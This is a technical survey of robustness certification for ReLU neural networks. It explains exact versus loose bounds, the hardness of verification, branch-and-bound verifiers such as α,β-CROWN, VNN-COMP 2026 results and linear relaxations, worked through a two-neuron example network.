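# Exact bounds in neural network certification: when a robustness certificate is exact, and how networks not trained for verification are certified

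## Robustness certificates and what makes a bound exact

A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that no permitted change to an input can make a neural network produce a forbidden output. In the usual example, someone changes each pixel of a correctly labelled image by an amount too small to notice, and an image classifier then gives it a different label. Researchers call such altered inputs adversarial examples. They first responded by building defences and testing them against attacks, with poor results. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, report that attackers broke one defence within five days, and that one group's attacks defeated seven defences published at a single conference in 2018. A certificate is meant to end this contest by covering every attack of a stated kind, including attacks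 that nobody has thought of yet.

For most certificates, the verifier (the program that looks for the proof) computes an upper bound on how badly the network can behave over all permitted inputs. A low enough bound proves that the network is robust. If the bound is higher than the true worst case, the verifier can fail to certify a network that is robust. A bound is exact when it equals the true worst case. Exact bounds are hard to compute, for reasons that come from the theory of computation.

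### The verification problem

A feedforward ReLU network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming vector by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of constants, and applies the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), to every entry, so x_{k+1} = ReLU(W_k x_k + b_k), where x_0 is the input. A last linear layer produces one score per class, and the network's label is the class with the highest score. Each neuron is either off (its output is 0) or on (ReLU leaves its value unchanged). As long as no neuron switches, the network is a linear function plus a constant.

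The allowed inputs usually form a box. An attacker starts from a test image with correct label y and may move each pixel up or down by at most ε. For a given wrong label y′, the violation φ(x) is the score of y′ minus the score of y at the input x. If φ is negative everywhere in the box, no permitted change can lift y′ above y. The question is therefore about a maximum,

φ* = max φ(x) over all x in the box,

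and the property holds when φ* is below 0. A classifier with ten classes has nine wrong labels, and an image earns its certificate only when all nine maxima are negative.

Nobody can find φ* by trying inputs one at a time, since the box holds infinitely many. Two cheaper numbers enclose it. Any single input in the box gives a lower bound, because φ at that input cannot exceed the maximum. The standard way to hunt for a bad input is projected gradient descent, or PGD: start somewhere in the box, take a step in a direction that raises φ, move back to the nearest point of the box if the step has left it, and repeat. PGD climbs to a local peak. Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues, in *Efficient Neural Network Verification with Exactness Characterization*, point out that the distance between this peak and the global one is unknown, so a failed attack cannot serve as a proof. From the other side,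 a verifier computes a number U that φ* cannot exceed. Writing x̂ for the best input that the attack has found,

φ(x̂) ≤ φ* ≤ U.

If U is negative, so is φ*, and the certificate is complete. If φ(x̂) is zero or positive, x̂ is a counterexample. If U is zero or positive and φ(x̂) is negative, these values don't determine whether φ* is negative.

### Interval bounds and a network with two neurons

The simplest way to get U is interval bound propagation (IBP), which computes a lower and an upper limit for every neuron, layer by layer. For the upper limit of a weighted sum, IBP uses the upper limit of each input with a positive weight and the lower limit of each input with a negative weight. For the lower limit, it swaps these choices. Applying ReLU to both limits then gives limits on the neuron's output.

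A very small network shows what this procedure loses. Raghunathan and colleagues used it to compare two other kinds of bound. Call it Network A:

F(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2), with x1 and x2 in [−1, 1].

The true maximum of F on the box is 2. For any two numbers a and b, ReLU(a) + ReLU(b) equals the largest of 0, a, b and a + b. With a = x1 + x2 and b = x1 − x2, F is therefore the largest of 0, x1 + x2, x1 − x2 and 2·x1, and none of these exceeds 2 on the box. The input (1, 0) gives 1 + 1 = 2, so it attains this maximum, as does every other point on the edge x1 = 1.

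Interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 4, twice the true maximum. Both x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 lie between −2 and 2, so after the ReLU each neuron lies between 0 and 2, and their sum is bounded between 0 and 4. Each neuron's own range is correct, because interval arithmetic is optimal for the first layer, where the inputs vary independently, as Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) note in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*. The error comes from adding the ranges, which don't record that both neurons depend on the same x2. The neurons can't both reach 2 at once, since the first does so only if x2 = 1 and the second only if x2 = −1.

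To turn Network A into a verification problem, we fix a threshold t and set φ = F − t. This corresponds to a classifier in which the wrong class scores F and the right class always scores t. The relaxation gap, the difference between the bound and the true maximum, is 2 for every t, but its consequences depend on t.

| Threshold t | True maximum of φ | Interval bound on φ | Does the property hold? | Result from the interval bound |
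|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | No | Undecided |
| 3 | −1 | 1 | Yes | Undecided |
| 5 | −3 | −1 | Yes | Certified |

The network is robust for every t above 2, but interval bounds can prove this only for t above 4.

PGD can also fail on this network. At the starting point (0.5, 0.2), both neurons are on and the gradient of F is (2, 0), so the search moves to the edge x1 = 1, where F reaches 2. At (−0.5, 0.2), both neurons are off and F is 0 there and at every nearby input, so the gradient is zero and the search never moves. F is flat in this way over a quarter of the box. With t = 1, an attack that starts in the flat region returns φ = −1 and finds no violation, although the true maximum is +1.

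### Soundness, completeness and hardness

A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false property. Interval bounds are sound, since U can never fall below φ*. A sound verifier is also complete if, given enough time, it settles every query with either a proof or a counterexample. The row for t = 3 shows that interval bounds are incomplete. Tjeng and colleagues explain that a complete verifier works with the exact set of outputs the network can produce from the box, while an incomplete verifier works with a larger, simpler set that contains it. They add that under a time limit a complete verifier, like an incomplete one, resolves only some of its queries, though a longer limit lets it resolve more.

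The difficulty is time, because verifying ReLU networks is NP-hard. A fast algorithm for it would yield fast algorithms for a huge family of problems that most computer scientists believe have none. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) describes a construction that makes the reason easy to see. It starts with any graph, which is a set of points with edges between some of them. Each point i has an input x_i in [0, 1], and each edge between i and j has two neurons, ReLU(x_i − x_j) and ReLU(x_j − x_i), which add up to |x_i − x_j|. The network's output is the total over all edges. If every input except one is held fixed, the output is a convex function of the remaining input, so moving that input to 0 or 1, whichever gives the larger output, never lowers the output. After this is done for each input in turn, every input is 0 or 1, the points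 fall into two groups, and the output is the number of edges between the groups.

The maximum of this single-hidden-layer network is therefore the answer to MAX-CUT, the NP-hard problem of dividing a graph so that as many edges as possible cross the divide. For a triangle, any division leaves at least one edge uncut, so the true maximum is 2. Interval bounds give 6 because they let all six neurons reach 1 at the same time. The problem is hard because it requires working out which neurons can be large together, and interval bounds discard that information.

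The general NP-completeness result dates from 2017, when Guy Katz and co-authors claimed it in the paper that introduced the solver Reluplex, but their proof had gaps. It encodes 3-SAT, the question of whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions with three terms each. Small groups of neurons act as NOT, OR and AND. A network's inputs are real numbers, however, so the encoding also needs a device that accepts only 0 and 1. In *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2021) showed that the original device also accepted other values. They replaced it with one that computes ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½, which on [0, 1] is zero only at 0 and 1.

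Their second repair concerns what counts as a short proof that a violation exists. Katz and co-authors had not shown that the coordinates of a bad input can always be written down briefly, so Sälzer and Lange use the pattern of on and off neurons instead. Once the pattern is fixed, every ReLU becomes a set of linear constraints, and linear programming, which runs in polynomial time, either finds a bad input that matches the pattern or shows that there is none. The problem is therefore tractable when the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, and the difficulty comes from the number of possible patterns, which doubles with every neuron. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) notes that a network without any nonlinear activation leaves just a linear programme.

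Later work shows that exact verification remains hard even for restricted networks. Sälzer and Lange prove this for networks with one layer and one output, and according to *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026), it also holds for extremely narrow networks. Soltanalian shows that, under a standard assumption about randomised algorithms, the hardness does not depend on delicate coincidences among the weights that a little noise would destroy. Even after random noise is added to every weight and bias, no sound and complete verifier has polynomial expected running time on all the resulting networks.

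Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) prove in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that even approximating the maximum of a ReLU network within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard. Any such approximation would distinguish a maximum of zero from a positive one, which is already NP-hard. They also consider the brute-force method of listing every region on which the network is linear. A network with ℓ layers (including the output layer), d inputs and at most n neurons per hidden layer can have on the order of n^((ℓ−1)d) regions. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that 3-SAT needs exponential time, no method can do essentially better than brute force in the worst case.

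These theorems are all about worst cases, and Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify. Under the usual assumptions, the theorems rule out a fast verifier that is right about every network. A fast bound could still be exact on some networks, and there could be conditions that identify which ones. Dvijotham and colleagues were looking for such conditions.

### Four meanings of "exact"

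The literature uses the word "exact" for at least four different things, and a single paper may use several of them.

"Exact" sometimes describes an algorithm, in which case it means complete. Tjeng and colleagues write the network as a mixed-integer programme, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers, and call their accuracy figures exact because the solver decides every case. Their verifier uses branch and bound, which splits the problem into subproblems and works through them.

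In a second sense, a bound U is exact if it equals φ* for a particular network, box and φ. An incomplete method can produce such a bound. Suppose that x2 in Network A is fixed at 0 and only x1 varies. Both neurons then range from 0 to 1, and the interval bound and the true maximum are both 2. On the full box, the same method is off by 2. Exactness in this sense depends on both the method and the instance, so it makes little sense to call interval bounds, or any other relaxation, exact or inexact without specifying the instance.

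A stricter use of the term also requires a witness, an allowed input at which φ equals the bound. Dvijotham and colleagues call a bound tight if some input attains it. Zhang (2020), in *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples*, instead looks for the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification. The certificate then gives a lower bound on the size of that perturbation, and Zhang calls it exact if it also supplies such a perturbation whose size equals the bound. Because φ is continuous and the box includes its edges, some input always attains the maximum, so any bound equal to φ* has a witness. However, a solver may return the correct value without an input that attains it. Zhang studies a semidefinite relaxation, which replaces the network's activations with a matrix, and one can read an input off that matrix only if it has rank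 one. If a rank-one solution exists alongside others, the usual solver tends to return one of the others. Zhang does not call the relaxation tight in that case, even though its value is correct.

An attack can supply the witness that proves a verifier's bound exact. If a verifier reports U and PGD finds an input x̂ with φ(x̂) = U, then φ*, which lies between the two values, must also equal U. The bound is therefore exact and the attack optimal, even if the verifier is incomplete or PGD had a lucky starting point. For Network A, a verifier that returns 2 and an attack that reaches the point (1, 0.2) together prove that the maximum is 2. If the attack falls short of the bound by δ, the relaxation gap is at most δ. A large difference can result from a loose bound or a weak attack. The interval bound of 4 and the attack's value of 2 were consistent with either explanation, and it took a separate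 argument (F as the largest of four terms) to show that the bound was loose. Zhang raises the same concern about real networks, where a pessimistic certificate may reflect either an overly conservative method or a weakness that no attack has found.

The last meaning is the weakest. Dvijotham and colleagues use "exact verification" to mean that the algorithm either proves the property or establishes that it is untrue, and the sign of φ* is enough for this. With t = 5, interval bounds correctly prove the property for Network A even though they miss the maximum by 2. Disproving a property doesn't require the exact maximum either, only a positive lower bound on φ*, which a single input can provide. With t = 1, the input (0.6, 0) gives F = 1.2 and φ = 0.2, which refutes the property although this input is far from the worst one. The interval bound of 3 does not refute it, because the interval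 bound is also positive at t = 3, where the property is true.

An exact bound always gives a correct verdict, but a verifier can give correct verdicts without one. A complete verifier does so on every query and may never compute φ*, because it can search for an input with φ ≥ 0 and stop at the first one it finds. It is clearer to use "exact" only for a bound that equals φ*, "tight" only when comparing one bound with another, and "complete" for an algorithm that gives a correct verdict on every query.

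### From one input to a test set

Papers on verification usually report percentages over a test set rather than φ* for single images. Verified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and the verifier certifies as robust. PGD accuracy is the share that the network classifies correctly and on which PGD finds no adversarial example. The quantity of interest is true robust accuracy, the share that the network classifies correctly and for which no adversarial example exists. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki and Adibi, 2026) explains why it lies between the other two. A sound verifier certifies only robust inputs, so verified accuracy never exceeds true robust accuracy. An input with a known adversarial example is not robust, so PGD accuracy is never lower than true robust accuracy. The paper calls robust inputs without a certificate false negatives.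 Nobody can count these directly, because the verifier and the attack give the same results for them as for vulnerable inputs that the attack has missed.

Network A with thresholds t = 1, 3 and 5 can serve as a test set of three inputs. The true robust accuracy is two thirds. Interval bounds certify only t = 5, so the verified accuracy is one third. An attack with a good starting point finds an adversarial example for t = 1, which gives an estimated robust accuracy of two thirds. An attack stuck in the flat region finds none, which gives an estimate of 100%.

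For real networks, the bracket on robust accuracy can be wide. Raghunathan and colleagues report a network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, for which PGD causes errors on 9% of inputs and their certificate guarantees an error of at most 18%. Its true robust accuracy is therefore between 82% and 91%. A complete verifier can close the bracket. Tjeng and colleagues did so for a different MNIST classifier with ε = 0.1, finding adversarial examples for 4.38% of the test inputs and certificates for all the rest. Closing the bracket requires only that the bound have the correct sign on each input, so verified accuracy is a coarse measure of exactness. A method may certify every robust input in a test set without computing a single exact bound, because each input's margin is large enough to absorb the looseness of its bound.

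### Networks trained with and without a verifier in mind

How close a verifier's bound comes to the true value depends a good deal on how the network was trained. A verification-agnostic network is one trained without regard to any verifier. *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* (Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2020) applies the term to networks from ordinary training and from adversarial training, which feeds the network inputs that an attack has altered, provided that no term is added to promote verifiability. The term does not imply that the network suits all verifiers equally well. Verification-aware training, by contrast, adds a bound or a regulariser (a penalty term) to make the finished network easier to certify. Tjeng and colleagues explain the difference using the worst-case loss, the largest training error that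 a permitted perturbation can cause. Adversarial training minimises a lower bound on this loss, while certified training minimises an upper bound. An adversarially trained network may therefore be robust even though nothing in its training kept the verifier's upper bound close to the true worst-case loss. Raghunathan and colleagues use the wider term "foreign" networks, which also covers networks trained for a different certificate from the one under test. Dathathri and colleagues give practical reasons for certifying verification-agnostic networks. Industrial training pipelines are often difficult to change, and the need to verify may exclude training methods that produce robust networks. Sometimes the specification itself contains a network, such as a generative model of realistic changes in lighting, and the verifier has to handle that network even if the classifier is easy to certify.

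## Verifiers that are exact because they check every case

A complete verifier works on any ReLU network, however it was trained, although training affects the running time. In principle, it could solve one linear programme for each pattern of on and off neurons, as in Sälzer and Lange's proof, and take the largest result, which is φ*. Twenty neurons have more than a million patterns, so a practical verifier has to rule out patterns in large groups.

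### One binary variable per unstable neuron

Let z be the input of a ReLU neuron and y its output, and suppose that l ≤ z ≤ u for every input in the box. If u ≤ 0, the neuron is always off and y = 0. If l ≥ 0, it is always on and y = z. Only an unstable neuron, with l < 0 < u, leaves a choice open. Tjeng and colleagues give each unstable neuron a binary variable, here called s, which is 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off:

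y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·s, y ≤ z − l·(1 − s), s ∈ {0, 1}.

When s = 1, the last inequality becomes y ≤ z, which together with y ≥ z gives y = z. Since y ≥ 0, z can't be negative. When s = 0, y ≤ u·s becomes y ≤ 0, so y = 0, and y ≥ z means z can't be positive. The sides of the box and the weighted sums between layers are already linear, so maximising φ under these constraints is a mixed-integer linear programme whose maximum is φ*.

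Network A needs two binary variables, one for each neuron, and both neurons have l = −2 and u = 2. The maximum of F is 2 in three of the four on/off patterns and 0 in the fourth, where both neurons are off. A solver avoids listing every pattern by first letting each s take any value between 0 and 1. This turns the inequalities into the triangle relaxation, the smallest convex region that contains the ReLU's graph. For Network A, the triangle bound on F is 3. One solution that reaches this bound has input (1, 0), both binary variables at ¾ and both neurons outputting 1.5, although each neuron's true output for that input is 1. The solver then fixes the binary variables to 0 or 1, one at a time, until no fractional solution can give a larger F than the best solution with whole-number values.

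Tight values of l and u make this search much shorter, because they shrink the triangles and show more neurons to be stable. Tjeng and colleagues' verifier therefore computes these limits in stages, starting with interval arithmetic and solving a linear programme for a tighter limit only while the sign of z is still in doubt. It also drops any class whose score can never be the highest.

They measured the effect on an MNIST network with ε = 0.1. Verifying an image took 3.5 seconds on average, including 0.08 seconds of search, and for at least half of the images the solver explored no search nodes. When they computed the limits over all valid images instead of the small box around each test image, the average search time rose to 56 seconds. This network came from certified training, which probably helped keep the search short. On other networks, the verifier handled more than 100,000 ReLUs,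 several orders of magnitude more than any earlier complete verifier. It also found the smallest adversarial perturbations two to three orders of magnitude faster than Reluplex.

### The same search as a logic problem

Reluplex is a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, a program that combines a search over true and false statements with a check on arithmetic. For Network A with t = 3, a violation is an input with F ≥ 3. The logic part of the solver might start by assuming that x1 + x2 < 0. The arithmetic part then finds that F stays below 3, so the solver records that every violation must have x1 + x2 ≥ 0. On a large network, such a record may involve only a few neurons, and it rules out every pattern that contains the same combination. *NeuralSAT*, which Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*,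 learns from conflicts in this way but uses approximate bounds on the network for the arithmetic check.

SMT solvers and mixed-integer solvers both end with a set of cases that covers every pattern. They differ in how they pick the cases and what they carry over from one case to the next.

### Branch and bound, step by step

In *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition*, De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2021) treat many complete verifiers as forms of branch and bound. For a maximum violation φ*, the procedure runs as follows.

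1. Compute an upper bound on φ over the whole box, and run an attack to get a lower bound. Stop if the upper bound is negative (the property holds) or if the attack reaches φ ≥ 0 (it fails).
2. Otherwise, pick an unstable neuron and make two subproblems. In the on case, z ≥ 0 and y = z. In the off case, z ≤ 0 and y = 0.
3. Compute an upper bound for each subproblem.
4. Discard every subproblem whose bound is negative, since it can't contain a violation.
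5. Split the remaining subproblems in the same way, until none is left or an attack finds a counterexample.

The procedure must end, because a subproblem with no unstable neurons is a linear programme and has an exact answer. These steps determine only the sign of φ*. To find the value of φ*, the verifier discards a subproblem only when its bound is no higher than the highest value found so far at any input.

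In Network A, the upper edge of the triangle for a neuron with limits −2 and 2 gives the bound y ≤ (z + 2)/2. Splitting replaces this bound with the neuron's true output, which is y = 0 when z ≤ 0 and y = z when z ≥ 0.

| Subproblem | Upper bound on F as a function of the input | Largest value |
|---|---|---|
| Whole box | x1 + 2 | 3 |
| x1 + x2 ≤ 0 | (x1 − x2 + 2)/2 | 2 |
| x1 + x2 ≥ 0 | x1 + x2 + (x1 − x2 + 2)/2 | 3 |
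| x1 + x2 ≥ 0 and x1 − x2 ≥ 0 | 2·x1 | 2 |
| x1 + x2 ≥ 0 and x1 − x2 ≤ 0 | x1 + x2 | 2 |

Splitting on the sign of x1 + x2 gives a bound of 3 for x1 + x2 ≥ 0 and 2 for x1 + x2 ≤ 0. The input (1, 0) already reaches F = 2, so the second case can't improve on it and needs no further splitting. Splitting the first case on the sign of x1 − x2 lowers the bound to 2 on both sides. The three leaves cover the box, each with a bound of 2, and (1, 0) shows that this bound is exact. The leaf x1 + x2 ≤ 0 covers two of the four patterns at once because the triangle bound is exact there. The same tree proves the property for t = 3. The triangle bound alone does not, because it gives only φ ≤ 0 and a proof requires φ < 0.

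A verifier can split the range of an input instead of a neuron. De Palma and colleagues cite evidence that splitting neurons works better on convolutional networks with around a thousand neurons. A poor choice of neuron may leave both subproblems almost as hard as the original, and most verifiers choose with a quick rule of thumb.

### How β-CROWN keeps the split conditions

A verifier must bound each subproblem separately, so the number of cases it can examine depends largely on how fast it computes bounds. Earlier verifiers passed every subproblem to a general linear programming solver. De Palma and colleagues replaced the solver with a method that bounds hundreds of subproblems at once on a graphics processor. This method and a new rule for choosing neurons together made complete verification up to 50 times faster on robustness properties.

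Linear bound propagation takes even less computation. It bounds each unstable ReLU with one straight line above and one below, then substitutes these lines backwards from the output to the input. This gives an upper bound on φ that is a single linear function of the input. The verifier then uses interval arithmetic to maximise this function over the whole box, including inputs that the split has excluded.

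Suppose the classes in Network A swap roles, so that the right class scores F and the wrong class always scores −1. Then φ = −1 − F. Since F is never negative, φ* = −1 and the property holds. In the case x1 + x2 ≥ 0, the first neuron outputs x1 + x2 and the second outputs at least 0, so φ ≤ −1 − (x1 + x2). A verifier that maximizes this bound over the whole box gets +1, at (−1, −1), so it can't prove the property, even though that input is outside the case (x1 + x2 = −2 there).

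The β-CROWN algorithm, which Shiqi Wang and co-authors introduced in 2021, adds the split condition to the bound with a multiplier β ≥ 0:

φ ≤ −1 − (x1 + x2) + β·(x1 + x2).

Inside the case, x1 + x2 is at least 0, so the new term never lowers the right-hand side and the inequality stays true. Outside the case, the term is negative, so it lowers the right-hand side at inputs the case excludes. The maximum over the box is now −1 + 2·|1 − β|, which is a useless +1 when β = 0 and the exact value, −1, when β = 1. For an off case, where z ≤ 0, the algorithm subtracts β·z instead.

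In a deep network, z depends on earlier layers, so the algorithm adds the term at the neuron's own layer and the backward pass carries it to the input. The verifier then improves all the multipliers by gradient steps. Any non-negative multipliers give a sound bound, so the verifier can stop whenever the bound is good enough.

The verifier α,β-CROWN combines this with a similar search over α, the slope of the line below each ReLU. According to Ladner and colleagues, it also uses cutting planes (extra inequalities that tighten the relaxation) and, for smaller networks, a mixed-integer formulation.

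Because α,β-CROWN searches for new slopes in each subproblem, a split can occasionally make the bound worse. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, measured how often this happens on five MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, for which they report tree sizes between 163 and 2,535. Depending on the network, the bound stayed the same or improved in 96.6% to 99.9% of the steps from a problem to its subproblem. A worse bound slows verification but is still sound, and the parent's bound remains valid for the subproblem. Because the bound rarely gets worse, Ren and colleagues split several neurons at once and skip the bounds in between, which cut average verification time by 17% to 30%.

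### What complete verifiers can settle in 2026

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has compared verifiers every year since 2020, currently on cloud machines of equal cost. The regular track in 2026 had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 queries. α,β-CROWN won, as it had in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). It settled 3,164 queries (94%), proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for 1,182. The rest include timeouts, errors and "unknown" answers. Vibecheck, which its developers wrote in two months with an AI coding assistant, came second with 3,108 queries settled.

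The overall rate hides large differences between benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Time limit per query | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| Sentence classification (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 20 seconds | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| CIFAR-100 residual networks | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
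| TinyImageNet residual network | 3.6 million | 100 seconds | 177 of 200 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |
| Binarised traffic-sign networks | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 480 seconds | 36 of 45 |
| VGG16 on ImageNet | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 18 of 18 |

Parameter count is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG16 is roughly 2,000 times the size of the vision transformers, yet α,β-CROWN settled every query on it. Some of those queries let the attacker change only one pixel, which presumably leaves most neurons stable. The transformers contain operations such as softmax that have no on and off cases, so splitting ReLUs can't remove all the looseness in the bounds. No tool proved any property of the traffic-sign networks, and all 36 answers were counterexamples.

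SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry, runs PGD and then linear bound propagation with no branching, so comparing it with α,β-CROWN gives an idea of how much the splitting contributes. On the collision-avoidance networks, 139 of the 186 properties hold. SuperSimple proved 54 of them, and α,β-CROWN proved all 139. The gap was narrower for the 47 false properties, of which SuperSimple refuted 38. Another benchmark includes networks rewritten to compute the same function with more unstable neurons. SuperSimple settled 52 of its 120 queries, and α,β-CROWN settled all 120.

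One benchmark encodes random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables as ReLU networks, much as the NP-completeness proof does. Four tools settled all 100 formulas, given about 100 seconds for each. Formulas of this size and kind are evidently easy for these tools, which is consistent with verification taking exponential time in the worst case.

Bugs or rounding errors can make a program lose the completeness of the algorithm it implements. The competition's organisers usually don't know the right answers in advance, so they count a claimed proof as wrong only if another tool produces a valid counterexample. This matters for the vision transformers, where a tool called ACT claimed proofs for all 200 queries and no other tool claimed more than 123. The benchmark's designers had removed most inputs with known adversarial examples, and they warn that it may therefore fail to expose unsound verifiers.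 On other benchmarks, the organisers recorded 94 wrong answers or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT and one for α,β-CROWN.

### Timeouts and unfinished searches

Many of these benchmarks deliberately leave out easy queries, so they are a poor guide to how often a verifier times out on an ordinary test set. A new benchmark in the 2026 contest provides better evidence. For it, Konstantin Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on six image classifiers, with 10,000 test inputs each and a limit of 1,000 seconds per input. According to Ladner and colleagues, 2,994 of the 60,000 runs (5%) timed out, with rates for individual networks ranging from 1.3% to 14.3%. All six networks came from certified training, so the verifier would probably time out more often on verification-agnostic networks of the same size.

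The network with the highest rate is a wide convolutional classifier for CIFAR-10 with ε = 2/255. Its verified accuracy is 60.3%, but its true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 60.3% to 74.6%, depending on how many of the inputs that timed out are robust.

A single unfinished search leaves a similar range for φ*. The best input found so far gives a lower bound. The upper bound is the highest bound among the subproblems still open, or the best value found if that is higher. If the search on Network A stops after the split on x1 + x2, it has computed three of its five bounds, but one open case still has a bound of 3, so the upper bound is no lower than at the start. Until the search finishes, its bound may be as loose as that of an incomplete method.

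### A proposal for Ising machines

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verification of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers*, propose using Ising machines to search the patterns of neuron states. Ising machines are special-purpose devices that look for the lowest-energy arrangement of many two-valued "spins". The Ising solver outputs a candidate pattern, and a classical computer checks whether it is consistent with the network's linear constraints. If it isn't, the computer derives a constraint that rules out every pattern with the same conflict, much as an SMT solver does.

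Spins are scarce on such hardware, so the paper also reduces the number that each neuron needs. An activation function with κ linear pieces takes log₂ κ spins, rounded up, instead of the κ spins that the usual "one-hot" encoding takes. A ReLU has two pieces, so it needs one spin instead of two, which explains why the paper reports half as many spins on MNIST. The formulation of Tjeng and colleagues already uses one binary variable per unstable neuron, so the new encoding doesn't improve on it for ReLU networks. The encoding saves more spins when an activation function has many pieces.

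Li and colleagues report that their conflict constraints make the search up to 13.41 times faster than standard baselines. They also prove that the number of rounds grows only polynomially with network size when depth and input dimension are fixed. But the exponent grows with the input dimension, and an MNIST image has 784 pixels, so the bound is of little use for image classifiers. The MNIST network on which they report the saving in spins has 96 hidden neurons, about a thousandth of the number that Tjeng and colleagues could already handle on ordinary processors.

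## Linear relaxations and the networks on which they are exact

Branch and bound needs an upper bound for every subproblem, and most verifiers get it from a linear relaxation. The most common is the triangle relaxation, which gave the bound of 3 on Network A, where the true maximum is 2. The same relaxation is exact on some networks, and several theorems describe which functions such networks can represent.

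### The triangle around a ReLU

Take an unstable neuron with input z, output y = ReLU(z) and limits l < 0 < u on z. Between these limits, the graph of the ReLU has two straight pieces, one from (l, 0) to the origin and one from the origin to (u, u). The smallest convex region containing both pieces is the triangle with corners at these three points. Its lower edges give y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z. Its upper edge is the chord between the two ends of the graph:

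y ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l).

The relaxed binary formulation of Tjeng and colleagues gives the same chord when s is at its smallest permitted value, y/u. The triangle is least accurate at z = 0, where the neuron outputs 0 but the triangle allows outputs up to −u·l/(u − l). For l = −2 and u = 2, the maximum error is 1.

Replacing each unstable ReLU with a triangle turns the verification problem into a linear programme. The variables are the inputs and every neuron's z and y. The constraints are the box, the weighted sums and the triangles, and the objective is to maximise φ. The network's true values satisfy all the constraints, so the maximum is at least φ*.

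In Network A, the two chords, y ≤ (z + 2)/2 for each neuron, add up to F ≤ x1 + 2, which gives the bound of 3. This is better than the interval bound of 4 because the weighted sums preserve part of the link between the neurons, which lets x2 cancel. But the relaxation does not link the two outputs. At the input (1, 0), both neurons receive 1, and each triangle allows any output from 1 to 1.5, regardless of the other neuron's output. Raghunathan and colleagues plot the outputs that the linear programme allows for this pair of neurons at a fixed input, and the region is a rectangle, although the real network produces a single point. F never exceeds x1 + 1 on the box, so adding the joint inequality y1 + y2 ≤ x1 + 1 to the programme lowers the bound to exactly 2.

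The triangle relaxation is exact on the same two neurons when they have negative weights in φ. Maximising φ = −1 − F pushes y1 and y2 down to the triangle's lower edges, where they equal max(0, z), the ReLU's output. The bound is then −1, the true maximum. The same reasoning applies to any network with one hidden layer in which φ gives every unstable neuron a negative or zero weight.

### Bound propagation as a cheaper linear programme

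Solving a linear programme with variables for every neuron is slow, and a verifier may need to solve many for each image. CROWN, which Huan Zhang and co-authors introduced in 2018, does not need a solver. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2024) points out that CROWN is mathematically identical to DeepPoly, another well-known method.

Both use the linear bound propagation that β-CROWN builds on. The chord bounds each unstable ReLU from above, and the line y = α·z, with α between 0 and 1, bounds it from below. Working backward from φ to the input, the verifier replaces each unstable neuron's output with the chord if its weight is positive and with the lower line if its weight is negative.

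Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues explain in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) that this procedure solves a linear programme by eliminating one variable at a time. This programme has fewer constraints than the triangle programme, so its bound is never tighter for the same limits l and u. The two bounds agree on F, because only the chords affect them. For φ = −1 − F, the result depends on α. Using the same α for both neurons gives φ ≤ −1 − 2α·x1, whose maximum over the box is −1 + 2α. With α = 0, this bound is −1, which is exact. With α = ½, the slope of the chord, which Fast-Lin uses, it is 0 and fails to certify, and with α = 1 it is +1. The triangle programme keeps both lower edges, so it does not require a choice of α.

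Both methods also need the limits l and u for every hidden layer. *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods* (Tang, 2022) treats several verifiers as versions of one algorithm that differ only in how far they substitute backwards to find these limits. Interval bound propagation does not substitute backwards at all, CROWN substitutes back to the input at every layer, and CROWN-IBP substitutes backwards only from the output layer.

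### The convex relaxation barrier

If propagation solves the triangle programme only roughly, verification might just need a better solver. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) tested this idea in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*. They first put the existing linear methods into one framework, which replaces each activation function separately with a convex region. For a ReLU, the tightest such region is the triangle, so no method in the framework can give a tighter bound than the optimum of the triangle programme.

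Some verifiers work with the dual problem, in which multipliers penalize violations of the network's equations. The dual can be taken of either the original network or the relaxed one. Salman and colleagues prove that the best bound from either dual equals the triangle optimum, so using the original network does not give a tighter bound.

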